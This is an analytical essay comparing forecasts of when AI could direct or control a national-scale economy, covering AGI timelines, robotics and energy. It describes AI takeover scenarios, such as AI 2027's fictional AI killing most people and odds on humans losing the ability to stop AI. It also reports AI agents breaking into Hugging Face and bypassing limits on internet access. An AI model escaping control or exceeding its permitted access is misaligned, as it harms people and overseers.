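In the October 2023 podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked when there would be an AI "capable of building a Dyson sphere", a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun. Christiano, a safety researcher who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, gave a 15% chance that an AI with this ability would exist by 2030 and a 40% chance that one would by 2040.

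Christiano found the question slightly odd, because such an ability depends on a civilisation's physical infrastructure as well as its AI. He called his numbers, which were six to nine months old, "pretty made up". He made a new estimate during the interview, about 60% by 2040, and couldn't say whether he preferred it to the earlier figure.

He took a Dyson sphere to mean about a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, or today's energy use doubled roughly 43 times. A national economy uses far less, so anyone who accepts his odds should think AI is at least as likely to reach national scale by the same dates.

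Nobody seems to have asked forecasters when AI will use, direct or control the resources of a national economy. They have instead estimated dates for events that would come before that or long after it, and they define those events differently.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable. In its scenario, a fictional American company has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual rules don't apply. People who have lost their jobs build the factories, while AI instructs them through phones and glasses. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month.

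By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. That summer the AI kills almost everyone, and by 2035 it has put rings of satellites around the Sun. So AI directs an industrial base of national size from about 2028 and controls one by 2030. (The scenario also has a second ending, in which people slow down and keep control.)

The team based these dates on how quickly countries converted their factories in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligent managers could do it five times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, explained the guess to 80,000 Hours. He thinks Elon Musk builds up industries perhaps twice as fast as other very good industrialists, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is thin evidence for a factor of five, because it rests on one unusual person and assumes that better management can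 shorten every kind of delay, including the time needed to build machine tools.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 20 times as many as the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. Denain and Rivière thought it plausible that production could reach 5–10 million humanoids a year three years after a sudden jump in demand. *AI 2027* reaches a rate of 12 million a year in about one year, though it counts robots of all kinds, not just humanoids.

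The scenario's doubling time is easier to defend. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to make everything itself, and faster while it could still buy from the human economy. They point out that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes. The comparison is weak evidence about mines and smelters, because a car factory uses steel and parts made elsewhere. But Binder's calculations, which include those industries, also give a doubling time of about a year.

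Kokotajlo had already moved his median for AGI (the date he thought it as likely to come before as after) to 2028 while he was writing *AI 2027*, which was never a forecast that AGI would most likely arrive in 2027. Later in 2025 he moved his median to 2029. He told 80,000 Hours that he put 80–90% probability on AGI arriving in roughly the next ten years, and the rest on much later dates.

He cited two METR studies as evidence for the delay. One found that the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling about every six months, which gave him a trend to extrapolate. The other found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although they thought they were working faster. The doubling has since sped up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time at 4–4.5 months, which on its own would point to an earlier date.

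### The other forecasts

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI, which could survive and grow without human labour, was plausible within five to ten years. She had earlier told Rob Wiblin that she expected AI to beat the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. Her short-term record is good, since she placed third out of 413 people in a contest to forecast AI developments, but that result is weak evidence of her judgement on robots and mines. Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens (Cotra and Lee).

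Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives his own odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates separately how long each later step would take:

| Time after AGI until… | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
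| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | – |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. GDP rises sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and people lose the ability to stop AI at about the same time.

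Epoch AI's researchers disagree with one another. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla, the group's director, and Edelman, its head of data, described the path they found most likely if politics doesn't interfere. On that path, AI can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people by about 2035, when the economy is growing by 10% a year. Robots follow about three years later, and machines can do nearly all human work by 2040. Asked how many gigawatts AI would use in 2040, neither would give a serious number. The joking answers were petawatts and yottawatts. One petawatt is about 50 times the world's primary energy supply.

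In the spring of 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, compared their median forecasts for economic growth. Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected 10–15 years. Barnett's median for growth of 30% a year was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would cause it.

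A panel of AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects AGI much later than most of these people do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the panel's median date is 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gives that condition an 80% chance, so its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Its definition is also stricter than most, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

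| Sense | Forecast | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do mental work | Kokotajlo: AGI | median 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
| | Cotra: AI beats the best experts at all remote computer tasks | early 2030s | Wiblin |
| | Alexander: AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Astral Codex Ten |
| | AI does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | most likely about 2035 | Sevilla and Edelman |
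| | Expert panel: AGI, strict definition | median 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| | Erdil: AI could do any remote job | about 2055 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Faster economic growth | Barnett: over 5% a year | median 2035–2040 | Erdil and Barnett |
| | Erdil: over 5% a year | median about 2060 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Directing | AI-run zones make a million robots a month | end of 2028 (scenario) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
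| | AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour | most likely by 2040 | Sevilla and Edelman |
| Control | AI rules and needs no people | 2030 (scenario) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| | Cotra: self-sufficient AI | more likely than not by 2036 | Cotra and Lee |
| | Alexander: people can no longer stop AI | most likely around 2040 | Astral Codex Ten |
| | Lee: self-sufficient AI | under 10% by 2046, median about 2076 | Cotra and Lee |
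| Far beyond a national economy | Christiano: AI could build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Patel |

Most of the "control" forecasts cover only half of what control means. Cotra and Lee forecast AI's self-sufficiency, and Alexander forecasts the loss of human power over AI. None of these forecasters gives a separate date for when AI will use resources on this scale. The closest substitute is a calculation that AI's electricity use would reach total US electricity use in about 2034 if it kept growing as it did in 2025.

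### Three parts of a forecast

When AI reaches the scale of a national economy depends on when AGI arrives, how long it then takes until machines can do physical work, and how long they need to build the mines, factories and power stations.

Sevilla and Edelman clearly separate the first two. They estimate that Americans spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do remotely, so AI without robots could perhaps raise growth to 10% a year but not to 30%. They base their three years for robots on a rough calculation about investment. $100 billion buys a million robots at $100,000 each. If those prove useful, investors put in $1 trillion for ten million more, and then $10 trillion for a hundred million. They admit that the price is optimistic, since by their estimate today's humanoids cost $100,000 to $1 million, and they still work worse than people.

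Binder's model is the best guide to the third part. In its middle case, energy supply doubles about four years after machines can do every job, and that doubling is enough for AI to direct industry on the scale of the American economy.

Two sums show how much the AGI date matters. One starts from Kokotajlo's median of 2029 and the other from the expert panel's 2050:

| | Early AGI | Panel's median |
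|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2029 | 2050 |
| Until machines can do physical work | + 3 years | + 3 years |
| Until energy supply doubles | + 4 years | + 4 years |
| AI directs industry on the scale of the US economy | 2036 | 2057 |

The totals are 21 years apart entirely because they use different AGI dates. Both assume short delays. Lee thinks going from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones would take 10–20 years. If the second step takes 15 years, and the third takes nine because a typical plant needs four years to build, the totals become 2053 and 2074.

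An early AGI date with slow robots leads to almost the same year as a late AGI date with fast robots. A late AGI date adds 21 years compared with an early one, slow robots add 12, and slow construction adds five. The AGI date is the largest source of disagreement in this comparison, but slow robots and slow construction together add nearly as many years.

The different definitions of AGI explain only a little of the 21-year gap. Cotra's standard is that AI beats the best experts at every remote task. For work at a computer, that is at least as strict as the panel's standard, yet she expects AI to meet it almost 20 years earlier.

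Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the second step. Cotra recalls that Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, yet his median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years away. That leaves around 40 years for robots, repairs and other physical work. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and mental work at the same time, so she thinks the steps will overlap and that adding their durations gives too late a date.

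The sums may also overstate the delays in other ways. The three years for robots and the four for energy both include time spent making robots, so adding them may count some of that time twice. People could also build many of the power stations before AGI arrives.

Forecasters also mix up most likely dates with medians. One of the two speakers in Sevilla and Edelman said his median could be a decade later than the path they described, because he could think of more ways for things to slow down than to speed up. Alexander's most likely date for AGI is 2031, but his median is 2034. His odds also show how unlikely it is that several steps all go quickly. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, and AI a 25% chance of taking over half of knowledge work within three years of that. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, but it is higher if whatever brings AGI early also speeds up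 its adoption.

### How hard the technology is to build

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Cotra, for example, has written that AI would probably invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to improve itself. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would quickly become far better than human experts, but sees no good reason to assume that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such inventions.

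Epoch AI wants researchers to choose one technology, define it precisely, state their assumptions about the number of AI workers and their equipment, and then estimate how long development would take. Binder's solar design is the only public example it can think of.

Epoch AI argues that technological advances can sometimes be predicted. It cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. They also support predictions of what is possible more than predictions of when it will happen, since Tsiolkovsky couldn't work out from his equation how long the engineering would take.

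Forecasters can judge some of what a superintelligence could build without knowing exactly what it would be like. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the experts couldn't build it, smarter AIs still might, because they might find a way that the experts had missed.

The main reply is that a huge AI workforce would make development much faster. Sevilla and Edelman discuss AIs that run a million experiments at once. One suggests this could make robots improve six or seven times as fast, while the other thinks engineers would still have to build a machine, watch people use it and learn what to change.

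An example shows how far each of them could be right. Suppose a robot needs five successive prototypes, and each takes a year to design and six months to test:

- With human designers: 5 × 18 months = 90 months
- If AI cuts each design to a week: 5 × 6.25 months = about 31 months
- If it also tests many versions at once and needs only three rounds: 3 × 6.25 months = about 19 months

The AI workforce cuts development from seven and a half years to about a year and a half. After that, more AI workers hardly help, because testing takes up almost all the remaining time. Engineers could shorten some tests by running a motor hotter or faster than normal, but then they would have to show that it fails the same way it does in ordinary use.

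This objection most weakens the forecasts of Dyson spheres and satellites around the Sun. Christiano said in 2023 that nobody knew whether technology could develop that fast. The objection matters much less for an industry the size of the American one, which could run on ordinary solar panels, gas turbines and machine tools. The one thing it would need that doesn't exist yet is a cheap robot that can do most physical jobs and that other robots can repair. Estimates of how many rounds of testing that robot still needs would be more useful here than another estimate of when AI can do office work.

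### Forecasts that can already be checked

Some forecasts about AI and its revenue have been too cautious. In late 2023 Erdil thought the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach $30–100 billion a year in revenue, but they took less than three. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic alone had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. Erdil considers revenue a better guide to AI's economic effect than test scores. He had already shortened his estimates somewhat because of it in Erdil and Barnett, and by the same standard he should probably shorten them again.

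Sevilla and Edelman thought AI would probably do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030. That may have happened already. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI had also used this model for its claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A computer can check many of the papers' proofs line by line, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

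Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent test results suggest the median expert in its own survey substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, although AI has often done better on tests than in jobs.

*AI 2027* was close on spending and computing capacity. It projected that companies would spend $400 billion on data centres in the year to early 2026, and the biggest technology companies spent just over $400 billion on capital projects of all kinds in 2025. It also projected that its fictional leading company would have 2 GW of computing capacity in late 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put her company's capacity that year at about 1.9 GW. The scenario's timetable for AI development can be tested at the end of 2027. Its robot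 forecast can't be tested until 2028, because the factory conversions it describes don't begin before then.

A Dyson sphere by 2030, to which Christiano gave a 15% chance, now looks less likely than it did. He thought it would probably require AI that could do human jobs within three or four years, that is, between late 2026 and late 2027. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), but people still set its priorities. Over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). AI would have to improve very quickly to replace people by late 2027. Even then, energy supply would have to double every 17 days for the sphere to be finished in two years.

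These checks mostly concern the first of the three parts. Forecasters who expect fast progress have been right more often about what AI can do at a computer, but their record is poor evidence of how soon robots will work in mines or how long they will last between repairs.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Several of these forecasts leave out the possibility that people will deliberately slow AI down. Sevilla and Edelman left out politics to get a baseline, but said that people would certainly intervene. Christiano told Patel that a complete estimate should allow for a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo agreed that international regulation could delay a robot economy but didn't expect any. Alexander includes regulation, and says it accounts for most of the chance that businesses take more than three years to adopt AGI. He notes that regulators have delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by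 only about five years.

Companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September, after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

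That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress, first within the industry and then worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. President Trump disagreed and promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

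Forecasters can therefore no longer reasonably assume that nobody will ever slow down. But a two-week pause makes no difference to a forecast measured in years, and a pause by one company delays AGI only if its rivals are behind it or stop too. The slower ending of *AI 2027* has this problem because the leading company gives up a few months of its lead to make its AI safer, then goes back to racing.

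A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement between the United States and China. Alexander gives only a 15% chance that talks would produce a good agreement, even if the American government wanted a pause and started negotiating now. But he thinks there is an even chance that, before AI becomes impossible to stop, an AI disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks did. That could make governments much more willing to agree.

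They would also have to check that the other side was keeping its word. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that inspectors could fairly easily learn to track where chips are and whether they are switched on, but that telling whether a chip is training a new model or just running an old one would take more research. He thinks countries enforcing a deal today would basically have to shut down each other's data centres and check that the chips were cold.

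A halt in training might delay economy-scale AI by less time than the halt lasts. Suppose a five-year halt moves AGI from 2029 to 2034 in the early sum. If all the later steps also move back five years, AI directs an American-sized industry in 2041 instead of 2036. If robot makers use the halt to do the three years of work they would otherwise have done after AGI, the date is 2038. The delay is then two years, unless the agreement also covers the AI that controls the robots.
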